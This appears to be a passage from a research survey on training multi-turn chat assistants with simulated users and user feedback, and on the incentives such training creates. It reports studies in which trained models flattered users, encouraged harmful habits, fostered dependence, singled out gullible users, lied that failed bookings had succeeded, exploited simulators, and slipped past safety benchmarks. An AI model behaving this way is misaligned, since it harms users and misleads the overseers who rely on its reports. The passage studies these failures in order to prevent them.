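Let $J(\pi, U)$ be a policy's expected score with people and $J(\pi, \hat U)$ its expected score with the simulator. Training looks for the policy with the highest $J(\pi, \hat U)$, which may not be the best one for people. Suppose 30 per cent of real users leave when asked which Portland they mean, but the simulated user always answers:

| First message | Value with the simulator | Value with people |
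|---|---|---|
| Book Oregon at once | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ask, then book the city the user names | 0.90 | 0.63 |

Training teaches the assistant to ask. Its simulated score rises by 0.20, while its score with people falls by 0.07.

For any one policy, the gap between the two scores has a limit. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, and that for every history and message, the simulator and people never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any set of replies. Then, over $K$ replies,

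$$\big|J(\pi,\hat U) - J(\pi,U)\big| \le K\epsilon$$

With five replies and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the simulated score could be wrong by up to 0.25. A small $\epsilon$ is also hard to guarantee, because training leads the assistant to send messages and reach histories that were rare or missing in the data used to build the simulator.

Training also favours messages that the simulator overrates. Suppose the assistant can choose among 100 messages, each worth 0.7 with people, and the simulator misjudges each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. The message that looks best will have a simulated value of about 0.825 on average, and the apparent gain of 0.125 is entirely error. Errors can also be systematic. In Guess My City, ArCHer's assistant learned to exploit the simulated player by confusing it with garbled questions.

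### How far simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulated users match real ones on τ-bench, a set of airline and retail customer-service tasks. They had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the service agent. Their similarity index, from 0 to 100, combines four measures of users' behaviour with the agent's success rate and users' ratings of the agent. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, a prompted DeepSeek model, scored 76.0.

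GPT-4o illustrates the differences in behaviour:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tend to volunteer all the details at the start. The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Phan and colleagues report 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when newer prompted models play the customer. They report the same 63.6 per cent with people but name a later agent, GPT-5.5. If they reused the earlier human result, part of the gap they report between people and simulators comes from the stronger agent.

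The reward can be as unreliable as the replies. GPT-5.1 rated the agent in these conversations as much more human-like than people did. τ-bench's automatic reward checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state, but people judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

These differences are hard to remove by prompting. In a trial on 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues described the discrepancies they had found in a simulator's prompt. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The human data are also an imperfect standard, since the participants were paid to play customers and had no real flight or order at stake. The behavioural measures compare overall rates, so a simulator could match people's rates and still respond wrongly to particular messages.

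*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more optimistic and concludes that simulators with detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when testing assistants. TRACER supports this for rankings. Its simulator ranked seven assistants by conversion rate in nearly the same order as people playing customers did, with a rank correlation of 0.955. But ranking finished assistants is an easier use of a simulator than training them, because assistants that have never trained against it have had no chance to learn its weaknesses.

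### Whether the gains carry over to people

To test transfer directly, Suh and colleagues trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulator, and then recruited 283 people to compare the resulting assistants on writing tasks. The basic prompted simulator and the fine-tuned one both started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The first two rows give judges' scores out of 100, and the last gives win rates against the assistant before this training.

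| Test | Before training | Trained with prompted simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the prompted simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| With a new fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| With people | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the prompted simulator gained 20 points with that simulator but showed no detectable advantage with people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its win rate with people runs from 46.5 to 54.9 per cent, so a modest gain or loss is still possible. The other assistant's interval, from 54.3 to 61.8 per cent, is entirely above 50 per cent. That assistant won 57.3 per cent of direct comparisons between the two.

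Suh and colleagues blame the prompted simulator's predictable replies, which make the user transition nearly deterministic. An assistant has less reason to learn to adapt to such a user.

The people in this study compared only the basic prompted simulator with the fine-tuned one. On WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, adding real opening messages and then random traits raised the prompted simulator's results:

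| Simulator used in training | Win rate over the original assistant on WildBench |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 55.4% |
| Real opening message | 59.9% |
| Random traits | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real messages | 68.4% |

Fine-tuning still worked better, but this may be partly because WildBench draws on the same source of conversations as the fine-tuning data. Prompting larger models did not significantly improve the results, but a fine-tuned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised the win rate to 75.0 per cent.

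The study's design also limits its evidence about long conversations. On each turn, participants chose between responses from two assistants, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Each choice therefore concerns a single message. The histories mix messages from both assistants, so neither had to deal with the consequences of its own messages throughout a conversation.

Fine-tuning doesn't make a simulator more realistic in every setting. On τ-bench, UserLM-8B scored 62.0 on the index, below most of the prompted models. It tends to lose track of instructions, which probably matters more when it plays a customer with a specific order to return than when it plays someone who wants help with a blog post.

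MIMESIS was designed to behave realistically and stay on task. Phan and colleagues trained assistants with MIMESIS as the user, using the multi-turn version of GRPO from UserRL, a 2025 framework for training assistants with simulated users. These assistants scored an average of 29.5 across eight environments and nine simulated users that were new to them, compared with 26.1 for assistants trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.

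A further method raised the average to 31.1. After each response, a coaching model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and writes a note $h$ on how to improve. The program then weights each token $y_i$ of the original response by

$$g_i = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \pi(y_i \mid s, h, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})]\big)$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply the weight responds to the note. Tokens that become more probable once the model has read the note get more reinforcement. The finished assistant works without notes, but the coaching is only as good as the simulator's account of what the user was thinking.

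The assistants trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine simulated users, but this doesn't establish that they would do better with people. In Suh and colleagues' experiments, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator also improved by 12 points with a simulator that wasn't used in its training, yet people showed no preference for it.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns from each. This reduces $K$ in the bound above, so errors accumulate over fewer replies, but it also misses any effects that appear later. They also suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes. If the assistant has learned to send messages that no recorded user received, retraining would require collecting new replies from people.

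## Why longer horizons can reward steering the user

Even a simulator that matched real users perfectly wouldn't make long-horizon training safe. If people rate an assistant more highly once they depend on it, accurate simulated users will too, and training over several turns will reward messages that make users dependent. The *influence incentive* is how much an assistant can increase its expected reward by changing the user's later state, including her beliefs, mood, habits and preferences.

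The argument that this incentive can lead to manipulation has four steps. The reward depends on the user's later state, the assistant's messages change that state, some changes that increase the reward are against the user's interest, and training can find the messages that produce them.

### How a reward can favour manipulation

The reward depends on the user most directly when she provides it herself, as when she rates the assistant or keeps using it. It can also depend on her indirectly. A reward based on the price of a car depends on what the buyer believes about the car, and a judge who scores a finished conversation reads the user's replies as well as the assistant's messages. The user plays no part in an outside rater's score for a single message.

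People often consult an assistant to learn something, so its messages are meant to change them, but the messages can also change them in ways nobody asked for. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface that exposes manipulative tactics, cites an experiment by Shen and co-authors in which assistants with hidden incentives shifted people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The measured shifts were short-term, but even a short-term shift can affect the reward if it lasts until the next rating.

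Ratings, sales and time spent talking are only rough measures of the user's interests, so changing the user in ways that raise these rewards can harm her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses *feedback tampering* to mean influence that makes a person's feedback more favourable without making her better off.

The last step can fail even when the others hold. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn it, and *pursued* if the learner actually does it. An assistant may never write a message that would increase its reward, or may have too few conversations to learn that such messages do so.

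### Where influence enters the formula

A message that makes the user easier to please raises the expected value of the next history, which increases the second term of the Q-value, $Q(s,y) = r(s,y) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,y]$. A myopic objective drops this term, so it can't give credit for a change in the user that raises reward only on later turns.

A message can also raise the second term by revealing something about the user without changing her. To separate the two effects, let $z_y$ be the user's state after message $y$, and $z_0$ the state she would have been in after a neutral message. Let $G(y,z)$ be the return when the assistant sends $y$ but the user's later state is $z$. The gain from influence is then

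$$I(s,y) = \mathbb{E}\big[G(y,z_y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[G(y,z_0)\big]$$

In the Portland example, asking users which city they mean makes 10 per cent of them leave, but doesn't change where they want to go. If nobody left, asking would be worth 0.90 instead of 0.81, so the gain from influence is $-0.09$. Asking still beats booking at once, which is worth 0.70, because the information adds 0.20.

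This comparison follows *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which analyses such problems with *causal influence diagrams*. These diagrams have nodes for decisions, facts about the world and rewards, with arrows from causes to effects. An *instrumental control incentive* exists on a variable if, under every optimal policy, the decision's effect on that variable alone could change the expected reward.

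In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system chooses posts for a user and earns a reward when she clicks. The posts affect her opinions, which affect what she clicks on. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to a reward. A conversation has such a path from the assistant's message through the user's later state to her later ratings. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses the term *delicate state* for the parts of the world that the system should have no incentive to control, and notes that the incentive disappears if those parts don't affect the reward.

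The path test doesn't require any numbers, so it is useful before training starts. For the same reason, it can't measure how strong an incentive is or show whether the change that increases reward would harm the user.

### Encouraging reliance

Suppose a user asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend and later returns with another question. She rates each answer between 0 and 1. Candid advice to talk to the friend earns 0.6 now and 0.6 later. The assistant could instead tell her to check with it before she answers any of her friend's messages. This earns only 0.5 now, because some users find it odd. But half of users come to depend on the assistant and rate its next answer 0.9, while the others rate it 0.6, for an average of 0.75. The next answer is equally good in every case. The two values are

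$$Q(\text{candid}) = 0.6 + 0.6\gamma, \qquad Q(\text{reliance}) = 0.5 + 0.75\gamma$$

With candid advice as the neutral message, encouraging reliance lowers the first rating by 0.1 and has an influence gain of $0.15\gamma$. It therefore yields a higher return than candid advice when $0.15\gamma > 0.1$, that is, when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above $2/3$.

A longer conversation gives the assistant more time to make up this loss. If the dependence lasts, reliance gives the higher return at any discount factor above about 0.46 when there are two later turns, and above 0.4 when the conversation never ends.

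A longer horizon also makes the trained model more likely to encourage reliance despite the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy encourages reliance in one conversation in 1,000 and gives candid advice in the rest. Over two undiscounted turns, encouraging reliance earns 0.05 more than candid advice. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained model would encourage reliance in only 0.16 per cent of conversations. Over ten turns, the gain is $9 \times 0.15 - 0.1 = 1.25$, and with the same penalty weight the share would exceed 99 per cent, if the later messages are the same either way.

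### Flattery that pays at once

The assistant could also tell the user that the quarrel was entirely her friend's fault. Suppose she rates this 0.7, but the quarrel gets worse and she rates the next answer 0.4.

| First message | Rating now | Average rating later | Total at $\gamma = 0$ | Total at $\gamma = 0.6$ | Total at $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid advice | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.96** | 1.20 |
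| Encouraging reliance | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.95 | **1.25** |
| Flattery | **0.70** | 0.40 | **0.70** | 0.94 | 1.10 |

Single-turn training on these ratings teaches the assistant to flatter. A flattering message improves the user's mood before she gives her first rating, so it can raise the reward within one turn. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which models learned harmful behaviour even when each conversation had only one turn.

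Extending the horizon makes flattery less attractive, because its later penalty now counts, but eventually makes reliance more attractive. Candid advice is best only when $\gamma$ is between $1/2$ and $2/3$. With slightly different ratings, there might be no such range, so developers can't assume that a moderate discount factor will avoid both problems.

### Two ways to miss manipulation

Single-turn training protects the user in one sense, because it doesn't reward influence on later turns. An assistant that gains nothing from the user's future dependence has less reason to encourage it. People may describe this as single-turn training "missing" manipulation.

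Raters who judge one message at a time may also miss harm that builds up over a conversation, which leaves the user less protected. A rater may prefer "You can always talk to me" to a plain answer because it looks kind on its own, but it may do harm if the assistant repeats it whenever the user mentions calling a friend. If raters give the warmer message 0.65 and candid advice 0.6, single-turn training will favour the warmer message, even though the user's later dependence adds nothing to the reward.

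Long-horizon training can create an incentive to influence the user, but it can also correct for what the raters miss, because a judge who reads the whole conversation may notice the pattern. If the user gives the final rating, however, the assistant may already have changed her judgement. Neither kind of rating captures harm that appears only after the conversation ends.

### Teaching, selling and manipulation

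Suppose a maths tutor sets an exercise that is harder than the student would like. The student rates the lesson 0.5, compared with 0.6 for a lesson with an easy exercise. Half of students understand the subject better afterwards and rate the next lesson 0.9, while the rest rate it 0.6. These are the same numbers as for encouraging reliance, so the hard exercise also has the higher expected return when $\gamma$ exceeds $2/3$. An objective that contains only these ratings therefore gives teaching and manipulation the same value.

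Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that a program for choosing maths exercises would be useless if it didn't change what students believed. They describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and find difficulties in defining or measuring each. Four cases illustrate the differences:

| Case | Source of the later reward | Hidden from the user? | Against her interest? |
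|---|---|---|---|
| A tutor sets a hard exercise | The student understands more | No | No |
| An assistant asks which Portland the user means | The assistant learns the destination | No | No |
| A salesman invents a rival buyer | The customer fears losing the car | Yes | Usually |
| A companion chatbot pleads with the user not to leave | The conversation continues | Not necessarily | Often |

Definitions based on hidden influence fit the salesman well. Susser and co-authors define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* also requires covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The influence doesn't have to involve a false statement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a flight by telling her about real plane crashes.

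The companion is a harder case because a user may understand that its pleas are meant to keep her talking and still feel too guilty to leave. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider covertness a likely requirement for manipulation. On their account, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice, which seems too strong for a user who can close the window. The companion supports the argument in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that covertness is a useful sign of manipulation but that tying the two together too closely causes problems.

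Requiring intent makes manipulation harder to identify. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. But reinforcement learning can make pleas more frequent simply because they preceded high rewards, so their frequency doesn't show that the assistant plans their effect. Researchers also don't agree on how to measure such planning. Baron's definition, written for human manipulators, requires only that the person have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A definition without intent, however, could count a harmful message that the assistant produced once by chance during training.

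Kenton and co-authors define manipulation by language agents without requiring intent. Under their definition, a system manipulates a person if her response benefits the system and the influence bypasses her reasoning, leaves her with a faulty mental state or has harmful consequences. They acknowledge that this may include harmless cases, such as a story that plays on the reader's emotions.

Judging harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the companion, when the user might have called a friend or spent the evening alone. For training, it seems clearest to treat the incentive to influence the user as a property of the reward and the user transition, and to judge separately whether the resulting influence is manipulative. That judgement is harder when the user's own view of what is good for her changes.

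### Users whose preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such changes. Their *dynamic-reward* process adds a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which determines how she evaluates each action. The transition becomes

$$p(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

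so an action can change both the situation and the person's way of judging it.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He initially rates this at $-100$, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates further exposure at $+100$. If the objective is the sum of Bob's ratings at each step, exposing him is optimal for any horizon longer than two steps. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him the theories and the later Bob would want it always to do so.

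Adding up ratings can favour influence even when the person never wants it. In another example, the person's initial self gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Her influenced self gives 25 and 20 respectively. Leaving her alone for three steps earns 15 points. Influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns $0 + 20 + 25 = 45$. Both selves prefer to be left alone, but the influenced self rates everything 20 points higher. The dependent user in the reliance example also rates an equally good answer higher.

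An alternative objective uses only the person's initial preferences. The system would then leave Bob alone unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when training began, in which case it would keep him one. This objective can also change people. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but satisfying it turns him into someone who dislikes being a poet and rates each further step at $-10$.

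Evaluating outcomes only by Bob's final preferences is worse for him, because manipulating him becomes optimal even with a horizon of one step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this objective to standard training from human feedback, in which people judge responses after reading them. The comparison is loose when the raters are paid labellers, because their judgement changes rather than the user's.

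They compare eight objectives, each of which can either reward undesirable influence or be so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. This suggests that measuring preferences better won't be enough, because someone still has to decide which preferences should count.

### What the horizon changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence by comparing a policy with an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes how likely her cognitive state is to develop in different ways. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences her. Unlike the definition of an instrumental control incentive, this one includes side effects that don't themselves increase the reward.

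Inaction is hard to define for a chat assistant, because even an assistant that never replies would affect the user, probably by annoying her. The reliance example uses candid advice as its baseline, but a different baseline would give a different influence gain.

They prove a general result for a simple case with two cognitive states, predictable transitions and a change that the person can't reverse. If the long-run average rating after the change is higher than the best average available without it, influencing the person is optimal once the horizon is long enough. This is because the loss from bringing about the change is fixed, while the gain recurs at every later step. In the reliance example, the loss is 0.1 and the recurring gain is 0.15.

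The theorem doesn't show that the change is harmful. A lesson that gives a student a permanent love of mathematics could meet the same conditions. The theorem doesn't cover users who recover from the influence or lose patience with the assistant, although influencing them may still increase the assistant's reward.

More generally, Carroll, Foote and colleagues identify three effects of a longer horizon. It can make slower kinds of influence possible, give the system time to recover the reward it loses by pursuing them, and reveal long-term losses that a short horizon leaves out. They illustrate the third effect with clickbait, which attracts immediate clicks but leaves users disappointed with later recommendations, much as flattery reduces the later rating.

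These effects can oppose each other within a single problem. In one of their constructed examples, influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, unprofitable from two to five, optimal from six to 15, and unprofitable again from 16 onwards. A test at one horizon therefore doesn't establish what training at another will reward.

### Myopic training that isn't really myopic

Setting $\gamma$ to 0 doesn't always remove the incentive to influence later turns, because other parts of the training process may restore it. Krueger and colleagues study this through *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes its own inputs. The shift can be beneficial, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake, which changes the system's inputs but also prevents accidents.

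Their test for reinforcement learning is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the current step, while cooperating earns 1 more on the next. With $\gamma = 0$, a basic policy-gradient learner almost always learned to defect, as intended.

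The result changed when the researchers added *population-based training*, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though each learner's own objective was still myopic. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it tends to have a higher current reward and survive selection.

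Cooperation can also arise without a population of learners to select from. Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Because the agent usually repeated its previous action, it had mostly tried cooperating just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore overestimated how much cooperating raised the current step's reward.

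In a simulated news service, population-based training made click predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Because the researchers built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, the experiment shows how selection can exploit them but doesn't measure how often this happens in real services.

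Developers of chat assistants could unintentionally create similar pressure. Suppose they train ten assistants on single responses and keep the one whose users give the highest ratings over a month. If the assistants differ by chance in how often they encourage reliance, this selection can favour the one that encourages it most. Carroll, Chan and colleagues raise the same concern about companies that repeatedly retrain and tune recommender systems.

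A myopic system can also optimise a reward that already includes later effects, as the predicted Q-values in *Iterative Policy Optimization* do. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, YouTube's 2016 recommender chose one recommendation at a time but optimised users' predicted watch time over a whole session. They show that repeatedly deploying such a system and updating its predictions converges to the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, if the predictions are accurate enough.

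Whether training is myopic therefore depends on both the discount factor and the period over which developers measure and select results. In practice, long-term predictions are often inaccurate and users change between deployments. Carroll, Foote and colleagues leave open how much this limits real systems' ability to influence people.

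## Evidence that training on user feedback produces manipulation

An incentive to manipulate users causes harm only if training finds manipulative messages that earn higher ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether it does by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already safety-trained model, on simulated users' ratings until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour increased in all four kinds of conversation they tried, and the model learned it within a few rounds.

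### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

People who use a chat service seldom compare two answers, but some click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The current model holds conversations from new openings.
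2. A second language model, playing the user, rates each assistant message from 1 to 10.
3. The program averages the ratings in each conversation and labels the top sixteenth good and the bottom sixteenth bad.
4. KTO makes the assistant's messages in the good conversations more probable and those in the bad conversations less probable.

| Environment | Turns | The user's situation | What the model learned |
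|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | 1 | Wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Political questions | 1 | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Wants a booking, but the booking tool has failed out of sight | To claim success, avoid the subject or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks and encourage it |

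In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling her pharmacy's medicine to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and told her how to keep others from noticing. The same training made three of Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, behave more harmfully.

The researchers had to specify what the simulated users liked. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the rating model that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore can't show how common such users are, but it does show that a model that starts out behaving safely can learn through training to produce harmful messages that earn high ratings.

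### Targeting a small minority

Many people who talk to a therapist would rather hear a difficult truth than approval of a habit they know is harmful. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users, who reward harmful encouragement, with users who reward good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while answering the others appropriately. It could identify the gameable users because notes about each user described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

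An arbitrary cue also worked. In one version, the notes associated gameable users with the colour red and the others with blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes used the word "gullible". The researchers suspect that this word had made the model more careful.

In another version, half of the users were gameable, but the start of the conversation didn't reveal which ones, so the model had to find out by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. Harmful encouragement has a higher expected reward than harmless behaviour when the user is likely enough to reward it.

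Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the notes described thousands of doctors who were certain that methamphetamine would kill the user, and only one of 20 sampled responses advised him against taking it. Some of the reasoning mentions the user's dependence and includes plans to exploit it, which looks like evidence of intent. But a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at an answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

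### Tests and filters that missed the harm

The trained models often scored no worse than the original on two tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and one of toxic language. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. A model that misbehaves only in response to a particular cue will pass a test that doesn't contain it.

The sycophancy tests also measure something narrower than harmful advice. One adds the user's opinion to a quiz question, and the other asks for feedback on work the user claims to like or dislike. *FIGS* (2026), a paper on measuring sycophancy over several turns, points out that such studies mainly detect changes in a stated answer or opinion and don't score advice or actions separately. A model could pass both tests and still tell a gambler to keep playing. The model trained on action advice also lied consistently about bookings,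 so the learned behaviour extended beyond the training tasks.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in existing safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training examples. This did little to reduce harm in therapy-talk, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

The second mitigation was to have GPT-4o mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best, and combining the better ones did not reliably add their benefits.

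In therapy-talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. This is a risk whenever training selects the highest-rated conversations that a judge allows, because if users reward harm, those conversations will tend to be ones the judge nearly rejected.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to discourage people from booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was given the failed tool calls and instructions that described hiding errors as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

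### One turn is often enough

Therapy-talk and political questions end after a single rating, so the assistant can't gain anything by changing the user's later state. A myopic objective is therefore enough to teach the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues call it "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering" because the model mostly exploits how users already judge its answers and doesn't change the users in a lasting way.

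Booking assistance has two turns, but a lie about a booking can earn a reward immediately, because the user is pleased and doesn't yet know that the booking failed. An objective that also counted the user's rating on the day of travel would weaken the incentive to lie.

In action advice, by contrast, the assistant can get a higher rating by influencing a later state. After the assistant's first message, another model estimates how likely the simulated user is to take the harmful action, and the program uses that estimate to decide at random whether she does. If she does, she reports a good experience, which can raise the rating of the assistant's next message.

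Suppose a cautious message and an encouraging one both get a 6 from a user who is thinking about gambling. The next message gets an 8 if she has gambled and a 6 if she hasn't. If encouragement raises the probability that she gambles from 20 to 70 per cent, the expected second rating rises from 6.4 to 7.4. A myopic objective would score the two first messages equally. The training program would favour encouragement, because it averages the ratings over the conversation and gives every assistant message the same label.

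The experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Encouragement may also please an undecided user immediately, in which case myopic training would teach it too. Separating the two explanations would require training another copy of the model using only each message's own rating, and the paper doesn't report this comparison.

The assistant can also use a second turn to work out which users to harm. The extra turn gives it information, as the question about Portland does. When users' opening messages gave only faint clues, the model struggled to tell gameable users from others in one turn but had no trouble with two.

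Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was so unstable that harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly beyond the level seen with one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve. Neither the unstable runs nor that expectation is evidence about what a stable method would learn.

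Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, including a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that lead to better ratings. The booking assistant is even told that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless it mentions one. The researchers aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would. They didn't test with real users because repeatedly deploying the models would have been expensive and ethically difficult. For evidence from people, they cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and co-authors in which training from human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and programming questions.

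### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users, with a milder result. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart symbols users can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They fitted a reward model to a million responses, a tenth of which had received the reaction. They then combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the chatbot.

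| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People react to only about one message in 1,000, so the 28 per cent increase brings the rate to about 1.28 in 1,000. Each version answered at least a million prompts, so an increase of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7 per cent increase is less certain, because the researchers treat every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

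The trained models became more cheerful and said goodbye more often, sometimes in reply to a greeting. They also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users often leave a heart when a conversation is ending, so the models learned to end conversations. When the reward depends only on the current response, a model isn't penalized for ending a conversation early. A reward for longer conversations would encourage models to prolong them.

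Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. That correlation doesn't show that causing more reactions makes people return. The study also didn't measure manipulation or harm to users, although the largest increases in reactions came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

A more serious case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

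The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the company's early judgement, not the result of a controlled test. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't report training a version without the new reward.

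As in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the standard checks missed the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

OpenAI describes its reinforcement learning as rating responses to a prompt, so the episode is not evidence that a long horizon caused the sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. As in the quarrel example, that should discourage flattery but could reward making users rely on the model.

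### Giving way under repeated pressure

Some studies measure how finished models respond when a user keeps disagreeing with them. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports that models give up correct answers after a single challenge and do so more as the pressure continues. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduces a benchmark of 500 five-turn conversations that records when a model first reverses its position and how many times it does so. These studies don't test the effect of training. They also examine how users steer models, so they don't address the incentive for models to influence users.

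Multi-turn pressure can increase or reduce sycophancy. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests models on questions about images and looks for sycophancy in their written reasoning. On PathVQA, a set of medical image questions, the odds of sycophancy were about 2.4 times as high under multi-turn pressure as under single-turn pressure. On the other datasets, multi-turn pressure reduced it. For one model, Grok-4.2-Reasoning, the odds were about 41 times as high under single-turn pressure as under multi-turn pressure.

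*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested which attention heads make a model agree with the user by altering the output of individual heads. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Of the ten most influential heads in single-round conversations, eight were also among the ten most influential when the user rejected a correct answer and proposed another. This suggests that giving way later in a conversation mostly uses the same mechanism as agreeing in a single response, so a model could acquire the behaviour without any multi-turn training.

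### Companions that resist goodbyes

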